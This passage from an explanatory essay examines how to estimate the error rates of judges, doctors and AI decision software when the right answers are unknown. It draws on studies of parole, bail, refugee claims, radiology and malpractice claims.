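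The estimates depend on the assumptions that the judges at both stages apply similar criteria, work independently and can rank all claims on a single scale. As an outside check, Norris compared the estimates of consistency with refugee lawyers' opinions of the judges' ability and found a high correlation. Judges also became much more consistent in their first year, and newer judges were less consistent when they were busy. These patterns make carelessness or inexperience a more likely cause of inconsistency than deep disagreement about the law. An older study that Norris cites, by Partridge and Eldridge, gave 50 federal trial judges identical cases and found that consistently harsh or lenient judges caused only a small part of the differences in sentences. Those cases were hypothetical, but the finding suggests that comparing judges' average rates misses most of their disagreement.

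Norris uses the judges who hold hearings to check the judges who screen cases. If both groups tend to disbelieve the same kind of truthful refugee, the model counts rejecting that refugee at screening as a good decision.

### Parole decisions before and after a meal

All of these comparisons require that decision-makers receive similar cases. If one judge receives stronger claims than another, their award rates can differ even if they would decide the same cases the same way. The dispute over a well-known study of Israeli parole judges shows how hard it can be to tell whether cases were similar.

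Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, collected 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges over 50 days. Breaks for a morning snack and lunch divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier decision, leaving the prisoner where they are.

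If each prisoner's place in the queue were random, a judge would see similar cases at the start and end of a session, and the rulings at those two points could be compared as if they came from two judges. If each request also had one right answer, the disagreement bound would imply that these rulings were wrong about a third of the time on average.

Danziger and colleagues argued that the order of cases was effectively random. It depended mostly on when a prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room where they could not see the hearings or know when the judge had eaten. The judge chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case. The severity of the crime, time served and number of previous imprisonments did not vary systematically with the order.

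These characteristics did not include whether the prisoner had a lawyer. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in the same year that lawyers were more likely to be present shortly after a break. Suppose that judges release 60% of prisoners with lawyers and 20% of those without, regardless of the time of day. If 90% of the prisoners heard after a break have a lawyer and only 10% of those heard before one do, the release rate falls from 56% to 24% during the session, even if no judge becomes tired or hungry.

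Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to show that the drop in judges' favourable rulings before a break was overestimated. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, so if judges try to finish a session at a certain time, the cases they hear just before a break will tend to be short ones, which are more often refusals. *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, published by Nautilus, argues that the drop is too large for any psychological mechanism to have caused it.

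Two of the original researchers and two new colleagues studied the same parole setting with new data in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025). They analysed 804 rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008 and found that the release rate fell from about 60% to about 30% within a session. The pattern remained when they separated prisoners with lawyers from those without, and they found little sign that judges were aiming for a fixed session length. These results make it likely that a case's position in the session had some effect on the ruling, though less than the original paper reported.

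It is still unclear how the order of the parole hearings was set. Meier and colleagues cite officials who said that the Israel Prison Service set it at random, whereas the 2011 paper attributed it to the lawyers' arrival. Only about 40% of the prisoners in the newer data had a lawyer, so lawyers' arrival could not have determined most of the order. Until someone settles this, the fall in release rates is poor evidence of how many parole decisions were wrong.

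An organisation can avoid the problem by having a computer assign the work and keeping the records. In *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, a study of bank officers' credit decisions, an electronic workflow system set the order and the officers could not influence it. The researchers also tested whether repayment rates varied with the time of day a loan was decided, which would have suggested that the applicants differed.

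Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, objects to writers using the parole study's "hungry judge" finding to counter concerns about using AI in law. Even if that finding were beyond dispute, it would show only that human judges are inconsistent. A program could be more consistent and still be wrong more often.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

The disagreement bound gives only a minimum for the error rate. With three or more raters and one strong assumption, statisticians can estimate each rater's accuracy without knowing the right answers.

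Suppose three raters read the same files and each votes to award or deny. Their votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies must add up to 100%, so seven of the frequencies are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns: the share of claimants who deserve an award and, for each rater, the chance of approving a deserving claimant and the chance of approving an undeserving one. The seven frequencies are generally enough to find the seven unknowns if the raters' errors are independent, meaning that among deserving claimants, knowing that one rater got a case wrong does not change the chance that another did, and likewise among undeserving claimants.

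Dawid and Skene published the general method in 1979, using doctors' assessments of patients. An evaluator starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each rater's error rates. The evaluator then gives the more accurate raters more weight, re-estimates the probable answers, and repeats until the results stop changing. In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that two medical tests are enough to estimate the error rates if doctors use both on two populations with different disease rates. Each population provides three independent frequencies, and the total of six matches the number of unknowns: the disease rate in each population and each test's two error rates. This works only if each test is equally accurate in both populations.

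The arithmetic is simpler if each rater is as accurate on deserving claimants as on undeserving ones. If the accuracies of two raters are q₁ and q₂, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is A₁₂ = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂). Rearranging gives

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1)

Suppose that raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of files, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the last gives (2q₁ − 1)² = 0.64, where q₁ is rater 1's accuracy, so rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce exactly the same agreement, so the evaluator also has to assume that the raters do better than chance.

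In 2007, Spencer applied this reasoning to American criminal trials in which judges had recorded the verdict they would have reached themselves. Spencer compared these with the juries' verdicts, without treating either as correct, and estimated that juries were right in no more than 87% of the cases. This is an upper limit because a judge and jury who hear the same misleading witness are likely to make the same mistake, and their agreement makes both look more accurate than they are. With stronger assumptions, Spencer estimated that juries convicted about 25% of the defendants who were not guilty and acquitted about 14% of those who were.

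The assumption that raters make errors independently is doubtful even without software. Three raters who read a forged medical report may all believe it. Colleagues also influence one another. Asylum appeals in Switzerland go to panels of three judges, but according to *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions*, the chair alone effectively determined the result in 45% of cases. An evaluator who treated those panels as three independent opinions would overestimate the judges' accuracy.

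With three raters, an evaluator also cannot test the assumption, because estimating the seven unknowns uses all seven frequencies. Four raters provide 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, and the six extra frequencies allow an evaluator to detect some kinds of shared error, though not an error that all four raters always make together.

### When every rater follows the same AI

Now suppose an agency gives all three raters the same AI recommendation on every file, the AI is right 70% of the time, and the raters always follow it. Every pair agrees on every file, so the formula gives (2q − 1)² = 1 and an estimated accuracy of 100% for each rater. In fact, all three are wrong on the same 30% of the files.

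Officials do not always follow software, but even partial reliance distorts the estimate. Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time when working alone, with independent errors. The agency then introduces the AI, and each rater follows it on a random half of the files.

| | Before the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of each rater | 80% | 75% |
| Agreement between two raters | 68% | 73% |
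| Accuracy estimated from agreement | 80% | 84% |
| Minimum average error rate from the disagreement bound | 16% | 13.5% |

Two raters both follow the AI on a quarter of the files, and so always agree on those. On half of the files only one of them follows it, and they agree on 62%. On the remaining quarter both work alone and agree on 68%. Overall, they agree on 73% of the files, five points more than when both work alone. The raters have become less accurate, but a statistician who had only their votes would report an improvement.

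The disagreement bound still holds, since the real error rate of 25% is well above the minimum of 13.5%, but it is less informative than before. The estimate from agreement is wrong. Three language models trained on much of the same text would pose the same problem.

### Testing an AI system against itself

An evaluator can also look for contradictions within one system's answers. In 2023 Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed consistency checks for AI systems whose answers people could not reliably mark, based on logical rules that any correct set of answers must obey. For example, a sporting record cannot get worse from one year to the next, but GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, forecast records that did. In tests on bail decisions, they also found cases where a model granted bail only after they had added a serious crime to the defendant's record.

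The disagreement bound can also be applied to a single decider, such as a model that refuses a defendant bail but grants it when a crime is added to the defendant's record. If adding a crime can never be a reason to grant bail, the model must be wrong about at least one version of the defendant. If it makes this mistake for 10% of defendants, its error rate across the two versions averages at least 5%. The check doesn't show which decision is wrong. It also misses errors that don't break the rule, so a model that refused bail to everyone would pass.

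Helzner's 2026 method, which measures how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility, belongs to the same tradition. Helzner traces it back to psychology experiments such as the "Linda problem", in which many people judge that a woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This judgment must be wrong whatever Linda's job is, so the psychologists did not need to know it.

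In simulations with realistic amounts of data, Helzner's method measured an agent's coherence much more precisely than the beliefs and values behind its choices. An evaluator might therefore learn that a claims system acts coherently without learning which beliefs about back injuries underlie its choices. Helzner limits the method to comparisons within the same test design, such as one model at two settings, so it cannot rank models by rationality.

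### More consistent without being more correct

Agencies have long tried to make decisions more uniform. Fischman notes that the Social Security Administration justified its "vocational grid", a set of rules for deciding disability claims, partly by arguing that it would reduce inconsistency among its adjudicators. Uniform decisions are easier to predict, which helps people plan, and they are fairer because the outcome doesn't depend on which official handles the case. An AI system can easily provide both benefits, since it can give every official the same advice on the same facts.

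Some legal theorists would go further and treat agreement as evidence of correctness. If law is a matter of social fact, they argue, the result that nearly all judges would reach is what the law requires. This view is reasonable when judges reach the result separately, but much weaker when they agree because a vendor's software recommended the same answer to all of them.

Disagreement can fall while errors rise, as the strict judge who awards 20% of claims and the lenient judge who awards 60% show. Suppose that 40 of every 100 claimants deserve an award and that each judge makes 20 errors, the fewest possible at these award rates. The strict judge denies 20 deserving claimants, and the lenient judge gives awards to 20 people who do not qualify. The agency then introduces software that recommends 40 awards, 16 of them to the wrong people, so it recommends denying 16 deserving claimants. If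 both judges follow it, their disagreement falls from 40% to zero, but their error rate rises from 20% to 32%. The average number of deserving claimants they deny also rises, from 10 in every 100 claims to 16.

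## Outcomes observed for only some of the people decided about

When two judges disagree about whether to jail a defendant before trial, the defendant's later behaviour can sometimes show which judge was right. American judges make this decision soon after an arrest, mainly by predicting whether the defendant would miss court or commit a new crime if released. Court and police records can test that prediction only for defendants who were released, a problem known as selective labels. Even for them, a new arrest is an imperfect sign of a new crime.

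### A wrongful detention leaves no trace

Someone in jail cannot miss a court date, so a judge who jails a harmless person never sees the mistake, and a judge who jails everyone has no recorded failures. Suppose a judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants and 6 of them reoffend. If the only question is whether a defendant would reoffend, those 6 releases were mistakes. The 40 in jail might all have reoffended if released, or none of them might have, so the judge's error rate could be anything from 6% to 46%.

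*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) explains how missing outcomes affect software testing. Suppose a court has released 60 of 100 defendants, and a vendor sells it a program that recommends release for everybody. The program is right about 54 of the 60 released defendants, a score of 90%. Its accuracy over all 100 could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, because nobody knows what the 40 detained defendants would have done if released.

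Medical researchers have known a version of the problem since at least 1983, when Begg and Greenes wrote about verification bias, which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and a screening test flags 60 of them. Doctors send all 60 for the definitive test, but only 10 of the 40 whom the screening missed. The hospital's records then show 70 confirmed cases, so the screening appears to have caught 86% of cases when it actually caught 60%. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on detecting heart emergencies from electrocardiograms, connects the literature on verification bias with the literature on selective labels.

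### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Many courts assign bail cases to judges at random, or by a rota unrelated to the case, so a lenient judge's releases provide evidence about people a strict judge would have jailed. Suppose a strict judge releases 60% of defendants and 10% of those released reoffend, while a lenient judge releases 80% and 15% of those released reoffend.

| Per 100 defendants | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
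|---|---|---|
| Released | 60 | 80 |
| Released and reoffended | 6 | 12 |
| Released and did not reoffend | 54 | 68 |
| Detained, outcome unknown | 40 | 20 |

The lenient judge released 20 more people and saw 6 more of them reoffend, so the extra people reoffended at a rate of 6 in 20, or 30%. If a judge with release rate ρ sees a share m of released defendants reoffend, the general formula is

(ρ_L·m_L − ρ_S·m_S) / (ρ_L − ρ_S) = (0.12 − 0.06) / (0.80 − 0.60) = 30%

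where L and S stand for the lenient and the strict judge. The overall figures of 10% and 15% conceal how much riskier the extra people were. Even so, 14 of those 20 people stayed out of trouble, and the strict judge would have jailed them.

The calculation assumes that the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, a condition economists call monotonicity. It holds if the judges rank defendants by risk in the same order and differ only in where they draw the line. It fails if they worry about different people, for example if one is harsh on drug charges and the other on domestic violence. Suppose the lenient judge jails 10 of the 60 people whom the strict judge would release, and releases 30 of the other 40. The same court statistics could then reflect different reoffending rates among those 30. If none of the 10 would have reoffended, the 30 account for 6 of the lenient judge's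 12 offences, a rate of 20%. If the 10 include all 6 of the strict judge's reoffenders, the 30 account for all 12, a rate of 40%.

Norris's Canadian refugee judges often approved different people even when they approved the same share, which is a reason to expect that the condition often fails. But the strict and lenient judges' total errors can be compared without it. Let N be the number of people in every 100 who would reoffend if released, which random assignment makes about the same for both judges. The strict judge jailed 40 people, including N − 6 who would have reoffended, so the other 46 − N were jailed needlessly. Adding the 6 wrongful releases gives 52 − N errors. The lenient judge jailed 20 people, 32 − N of them needlessly, and made 12 wrongful releases, which gives 44 − N errors. N is unknown, but it cancels out when we subtract, so the lenient judge made 8 fewer errors per 100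 defendants.

That comparison treats a new offence and a needless detention as equally bad, and the ranking depends on this. The lenient judge's decisions led to 6 more offences and 14 fewer needless detentions than the strict judge's. Someone who thinks a new offence is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless detention should prefer the strict judge. Outcome data can establish these numbers, but the public or the legislature has to decide how bad each mistake is relative to the other.

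### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Doctors who differ in how readily they diagnose a disease may also differ in how well they recognise it. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) studied radiologists who looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays at US veterans' hospitals. The hospitals assigned patients to radiologists more or less at random. A missed case could be discovered when a patient the radiologist had cleared soon returned with pneumonia. Nobody observed whether the patients who were diagnosed and treated had actually had pneumonia.

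Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. If radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in caution, those who diagnosed it more often would miss fewer.

An example shows why this is evidence of skill. Two radiologists each read X-rays from 1,000 patients, and N patients in each group have pneumonia. Radiologist A diagnoses pneumonia in 80 patients and misses 5 cases. Radiologist B diagnoses it in 120 and misses 15. A's diagnoses include N − 5 real cases, so 85 − N are false alarms. B's include N − 15 real cases, so 135 − N are false alarms. Whatever N is, B has 10 more missed cases and 50 more false alarms than A. B is therefore the worse radiologist however we weigh the two mistakes, whereas either bail judge could be the better one, depending on how we weigh theirs.

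Chan and colleagues used a statistical model of the radiologists' choices to estimate that differences in skill could explain 39% of the variation in their diagnostic decisions. They also estimated that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, so less skilled radiologists, who are often unsure, have good reason to diagnose more readily. A hospital that required all radiologists to diagnose the same share of patients would prevent those who most need this sensible precaution from taking it. In the simulations, training radiologists to read X-rays better did more good than uniform guidelines. The 39% depends on the model's assumptions, but the finding that radiologists who diagnose more often also miss more cases comes directly from the records.

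The result also shows how the strict-and-lenient-judge method can go wrong. If bail judges differ in skill as these radiologists do, monotonicity fails, and the calculated 30% for the extra people released could be far from the truth. An evaluator can check for the worst failures by counting the reoffenders among each judge's releases. If a lenient judge's total is lower than a strict judge's by more than chance would explain, monotonicity cannot hold.

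### Testing an algorithm on released defendants

Software that scores defendants for risk is now common in American bail courts. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a 2019 estimate that over 60% of the US population lives in places that use it. To compare such a program with judges, an evaluator has to know what would have happened to people the program would release but the judges jailed.

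Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid the question with a method they call contraction. They take the defendants released by the most lenient judges, whose outcomes are all known, and use the program to pick the riskiest of them to jail until the release rate falls to that of a stricter judge. In the bail example, the evaluator starts with the lenient judge's 80 releases, 12 of whom reoffended, and removes the 20 people the program rates riskiest. If 8 of the 20 reoffended, the remaining 60 include 4 reoffenders, a rate of 6.7%, compared with 10% for the strict judge at the same release rate. Removing 20 people at random would have left about 9 reoffenders among the 60, or 15%.

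Contraction needs random assignment but not monotonicity, because every outcome in the comparison is on record. However, it never tests the program alone. The lenient judge had already jailed 20 people, perhaps because of something that came up in the courtroom, and those decisions improve the program's figure. The method also cannot test a program that would release more people than the most lenient judge does.

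Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied these ideas to about 758,000 New York City defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They trained a program on the released defendants, using only information available at the bail hearing, and tested it on others. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date, so that was the main outcome. In simulations, the program reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, it reduced the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates.

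These simulations assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. That may be too optimistic, because judges may have jailed the riskier defendants among those with the same characteristics. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also used contraction, which does not need this assumption, and the program still did better than the stricter judges.

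The most convincing evidence in "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" comes from defendants whom judges released. Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the paper's program scored as riskiest, and 56.3% of those released missed court. If judges had used information the program lacked to pick out the safe people in this group, far fewer of those released should have missed court.

### Hidden information and other aims

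A judge who departs from a program's ranking may not be making a mistake. The judge may know something that no database records, such as that a defendant's mother came to court and promised to drive him to every hearing. Or the judge may care about something other than missed court dates, such as violent crime, racial disparities or a defendant's young children. A study that scores the judge only on missed court dates would count both kinds of departure as errors.

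Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, worked out how much this objection excuses. The answer is everything, unless the evaluator is willing to make assumptions. If judges may care about every recorded characteristic of a defendant, or if the jailed defendants could have behaved in any way at all, then any pattern of decisions is consistent with a judge who predicts perfectly well. Two assumptions make a test possible:

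- Some characteristics, such as past missed court dates, matter to judges only as evidence of risk. Others, such as race, may affect decisions directly.
- The evaluator can place an upper limit on how many jailed defendants would have missed court, for example by using the records of more lenient judges.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants with a clean attendance record, and 6% of those released, or 4.8 people, miss court. A more lenient colleague releases 95 of 100 similar defendants, and 8% of those released, or 7.6 people, miss court. Even if the colleague's other 5 defendants would all have missed court, at most 12.6 of every 100 such defendants would miss court if all were released. So at most 7.8 of the 20 people the first judge jailed, or 39%, would have missed court. Now suppose the first judge also releases some defendants of the same race who have often missed court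 before, and 50% of them miss it again. If the judge had jailed some of these defendants and released the same number of the jailed defendants with clean records, more people would have come to court.

Hidden information cannot justify this ranking, because the 50% already reflects any private information the judge used in choosing whom to release, and the 39% is an upper bound for the people the judge jailed. Different aims cannot justify it either, provided attendance history matters only as a sign of risk.

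Rambachan (2024, *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*) ran this kind of test on individual New York judges, using the same period as Kleinberg and colleagues, and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic prediction mistakes. Judges who passed the test may also have made mistakes. The typical mistake was to underreact to differences in risk, treating people of very low and very high risk too much alike. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, consider this kind of prediction enormously difficult, even for experienced judges.

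A judge could still fail the test without predicting badly. For example, a judge who thinks people who missed court years ago deserve a second chance would break the first assumption, because that judge treats attendance history as more than a sign of risk. But the judge would have to value second chances enough to accept more missed court dates, and few judges defend their decisions that way.

Kleinberg and colleagues pooled all the judges and compared them with one program, implicitly assuming that the judges shared the same aims and the same access to private information. Rambachan drops these assumptions and reaches a more modest conclusion. The outcome he measures combines missed court dates with the number of people in jail, under the least favourable assumption about the missing data. Letting a program decide only the cases at the extremes of predicted risk, for judges who make mistakes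 there, never did worse than the existing system and improved this outcome by up to 20%. Replacing those judges altogether could improve the outcome or worsen it by as much as 25%, depending on how much weight detention receives.

### Judges who override an algorithm

In a court that already uses a program, the practical question is whether judges improve on it when they override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the United States to adopt a bail risk score. The data begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Judges there saw a recommendation to release or detain and often did not follow it.

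A judge may override the program simply to release more or fewer people than it recommends. To remove this effect, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the program at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they compared that judge with a rule that releases the 70% with the lowest scores. Any difference in misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, then reflects which people the judge chose to release.

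Judges jailed some of the people this rule would release, so the data don't show whether those people would have committed misconduct. Angelova and colleagues handled this by extrapolation, building on a method that *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used to estimate average misconduct risk by race. Suppose that, among defendants below a given score, three judges release 70%, 80% and 90%, and the misconduct rates among those released are 10%, 12% and 14%. Extending the line to 100% release gives 16%, the expected misconduct rate if the program released the whole group.

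Extrapolation assumes that the trend continues. Without that assumption, the third judge's record shows only that between 12.6 and 22.6 of every 100 people in the group would commit misconduct, because nobody knows what the last 10 would have done. Angelova and colleagues therefore also ran a version of their analysis that extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and put bounds on the rest, and it gave similar results.

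At the same release rate, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher on average under the judges than under the program, an increase of about 15%. When they overrode the program, about 90% of judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90/10 split in the version published in *The Review of Economic Studies*.

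The two groups of judges had similar demographics, politics and experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the program about equally often and for similar defendants, so a court that monitored only the override rate could not have told them apart. They differed in how they used information the program lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, which predicted little. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct. In a survey, the better judges put more emphasis on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on race and other demographic factors.

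The objection about other aims is easier to answer for bail than it would be elsewhere, because judges in this city may lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes. Disability judges and doctors have less clearly defined aims, so an agency would have to agree on the outcome its staff should be trying to predict before it could use the method.

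Making every judge follow the program would lose the skill of the best tenth of judges, while letting every judge override it would keep the mistakes of the rest, so the results support neither of the usual rules about human oversight. Identifying the best judges takes years of cases, random assignment and a measurable outcome.

### When the software decides whose outcomes anyone sees

Once officials follow a program's recommendations, those recommendations determine which outcomes officials can observe. If the program wrongly rates some group as dangerous and judges jail everyone in it, the court will never have evidence that the program was wrong.

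*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining a program on the results of its own decisions can strengthen an unjustified preference. The proof uses a simple population, which can be described as loan applicants who would all repay, 90% of them of one type and 10% of another. A program that starts with a slight preference for the smaller type lends only to that type. Every loan it makes is repaid, so its recorded success stays perfect while retraining strengthens the preference as far as the program's settings allow. Training on all applicants would have removed the preference. The paper proposes training on a worst-case estimate for the rejected applicants, which in simulated lending came close to the result of training with every outcome known.

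Standard statistical corrections often fail here. They normally give extra weight to released defendants who resemble the jailed ones, but if judges always jail a certain kind of person, no released defendants resemble that group. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the usual methods can fail for this reason even when the data contain everything the experts knew. One of their proposals is to treat the experts' decision as correct wherever experts consistently agree, but any mistake the experts all make would then be treated as correct too.

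Bounds can be computed without guessing the missing outcomes, and recent work extends them from accuracy to fairness. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, start from the legal question of whether an agency could replace its program with one that is as accurate and treats two groups more equally. They score each possible program on three measures, its error rate for each group and the gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions. A program is on the frontier if no other does at least as well on all three and better on at least one.

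Without assuming anything about why outcomes are missing, Liu and colleagues can sometimes show that a program in use is off the accuracy-fairness frontier. They then construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. To locate the frontier exactly, they must assume that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among people with the same recorded characteristics, those released and those detained would have behaved alike. A judge with private information would dispute this. The method is new, and Liu and colleagues have not yet published applications to real data.

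Another remedy is to randomize which judges see the software's advice, as researchers did in a bail trial. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, praises the methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for evaluating AI when the data come from the system it is meant to improve.

Without such a trial, an evaluator depends on officials making different decisions about similar people. Suppose the strict judge and the lenient judge from the earlier example both adopt a program that recommends releasing 70% of defendants, and both always follow it. From the lenient judge's previous record, an evaluator could tell that between 12 and 32 of every 100 defendants would reoffend if released, a range of 20. With both judges releasing 70%, the range widens to 30, and the lenient judge no longer releases extra defendants whose outcomes can be compared.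 The court's decisions are more consistent, but it has less evidence about whether the people it jails need to be there.

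## Patient outcomes and malpractice claims as measures of medical decisions

Hospitals learn more about the results of their decisions than courts do, because staff usually find out whether a patient recovered, died or came back. Evaluators have mostly relied on outcome statistics, such as death rates, and on malpractice claims, in which patients demand compensation for injuries they blame on poor care. Malpractice claims are like appeals in that both begin only if the person affected complains.

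### Negligent injuries and the claims that follow

Appeal records do not show how many wrong decisions went unappealed, and malpractice claims likewise do not show how many negligent injuries led to no claim. Localio, Lawthers, Brennan and colleagues (1991) estimated that number as part of the Harvard Medical Practice Study. They drew a random sample of 31,429 patients who had stayed in New York State hospitals in 1984. Nurses and records staff screened the files for 18 warning signs of injury. Two doctors then independently read each flagged file and judged whether treatment had injured the patient and whether the care had fallen below what an average practitioner would provide. A third doctor settled disagreements. The researchers then searched the state's register of malpractice claims for the same patients.

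The doctors found 280 patients with negligent injuries, about 1% of hospital stays when the sample is weighted to represent the state. Only 8 of these patients had filed a claim, a weighted rate of 1.5% (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.2%). The researchers linked 47 claims to the sampled stays, so the other 39 came from patients for whom the doctors had found no negligent injury.

The statewide estimates imply that about 1.5% of patients with a negligent injury filed a claim, compared with 0.1% of all other patients. These rates are the medical equivalents of a_w and a_r, the chances that someone appeals a wrong decision and a right one. Patients with negligent injuries were about 16 times as likely to claim, but they were so rare that they filed only about 14% of claims. Most of the other patients had no injury to claim for. Among patients injured by treatment without negligence, 0.8% claimed,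 about half the rate after negligence. Claiming therefore seems to have depended more on whether patients were injured than on whether the injury was negligent, although the rates after negligent and non-negligent injury rest on only 18 claims.

Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 patients a year and negligently injures 100 of them. At these rates, it would receive about 11 claims a year, only one or two of them from those 100 patients. If it halved its negligent injuries, it would still receive about 10 claims, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

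Localio and colleagues estimated that New York had 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims in 1984, a ratio of 7.6 to 1. People often took such ratios to mean that 13% or 14% of negligent injuries led to a claim, which would be right only if every claim concerned a negligent injury. When Localio and colleagues matched individual patients to claims, they found a rate less than an eighth as high.

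Patients harmed by negligent care may not file a claim because they don't recognise the negligence, have insurance that covers their losses, or don't want to spoil a long relationship with a doctor. Lawyers usually accept only the few cases likely to bring a large award. But an estimated 5,400 New Yorkers a year suffered serious disability from clearly negligent care and filed no claim, which is more than the total number who did file.

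The low claim rate is a fairly secure finding. A second team of doctors who re-read 318 files found about the same rate of negligent injury, though not in the same patients. The claim rate also stayed at 1.5% when the researchers counted an injury as negligent if either doctor thought so. The evidence that most claims lacked merit is weaker. Five of the 39 claimants complained about visits to a doctor before the hospital stay. In seven other cases, one of the two doctors had found negligence, and a single expert's opinion can be enough in a lawsuit.

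### Claims that ended in payment

In a malpractice claim, a payment to the patient is the counterpart of a reversal. *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) tested how well payment tracked the quality of care. Doctors reviewed 1,452 randomly chosen closed claims from five American insurers, spending an average of 1.6 hours on each file, and judged whether a medical error had caused the injury. In 1,441 cases there was enough information to compare their judgment with whether the patient was paid.

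| Reviewer's judgment | Paid | Not paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error caused the injury | 653 | 236 | 889 |
| Injury but no error | 145 | 370 | 515 |
| No injury | 6 | 31 | 37 |
| Total | 804 | 637 | 1,441 |

The result matched the reviewer's judgment in 73% of claims. In 16%, the reviewer found an error but the patient received no money. In the remaining 10%, the patient received money although the reviewer found no error or no injury. Payment was good evidence of an error, since 81% of paid claims involved one, but a refusal to pay was poor evidence of good care, since 37% of unpaid claims involved an error too.

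A researcher who read only court verdicts would conclude that most claims were unfounded, because patients won only 21% of verdicts. The reviewers, however, found errors in 62% of the full sample. Claims without an error went to trial more often than claims with one (23% against 10%), which fits the idea that doctors and insurers settle the cases they expect to lose.

The average claim closed five years after the injury, too late to help a hospital judge new diagnostic software.

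The reviewers were also fallible. When a second doctor re-read 148 of the files, the two agreed moderately well about errors, with a kappa of 0.63 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For missed or delayed diagnoses, kappa was only 0.42. The reviewers could see in each file whether the patient had received money, which may have made them more likely to find errors in the paid claims. If so, payment matched merit less than 73% of the time.

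### Knowing how the case ended

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five experiments with university students to test whether the outcome of a decision changes how people judge it. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His doctor decided to operate. The students read versions of such cases that differed only in the ending, and rated the doctor's thinking as better when the patient survived. In other experiments, they rated the decision-maker as more competent after a good result, or were more willing to let that person decide for them. They showed the same bias when judging gambles with money. When asked, students said that they should ignore the outcome, but it still affected their ratings.

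Outcomes can be legitimate evidence about a decision when the evaluator knows less than the doctor did, because a death may be a sign that the doctor overlooked something that isn't in the file. Baron and Hershey ruled out this use of outcomes by making clear that the students had all the information the decision-maker had.

Experienced doctors also judge care more harshly when the outcome is worse. In 1991 Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of cases in which a patient had come to harm. Each case had two versions, identical except that the harm was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of "appropriate" ratings for the care was about 30 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent.

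Injury severity seems to have had less effect on the reviewers for Studdert and colleagues. They found errors in 64% of the claims involving a death and 57% of those involving a minor physical injury, though the cases were not matched. A hospital can remove the bias from its own audits by giving the auditor only the part of the file that existed when the doctor made the decision. Studdert's team could not do this with insurers' files.

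### Death rates and readmissions

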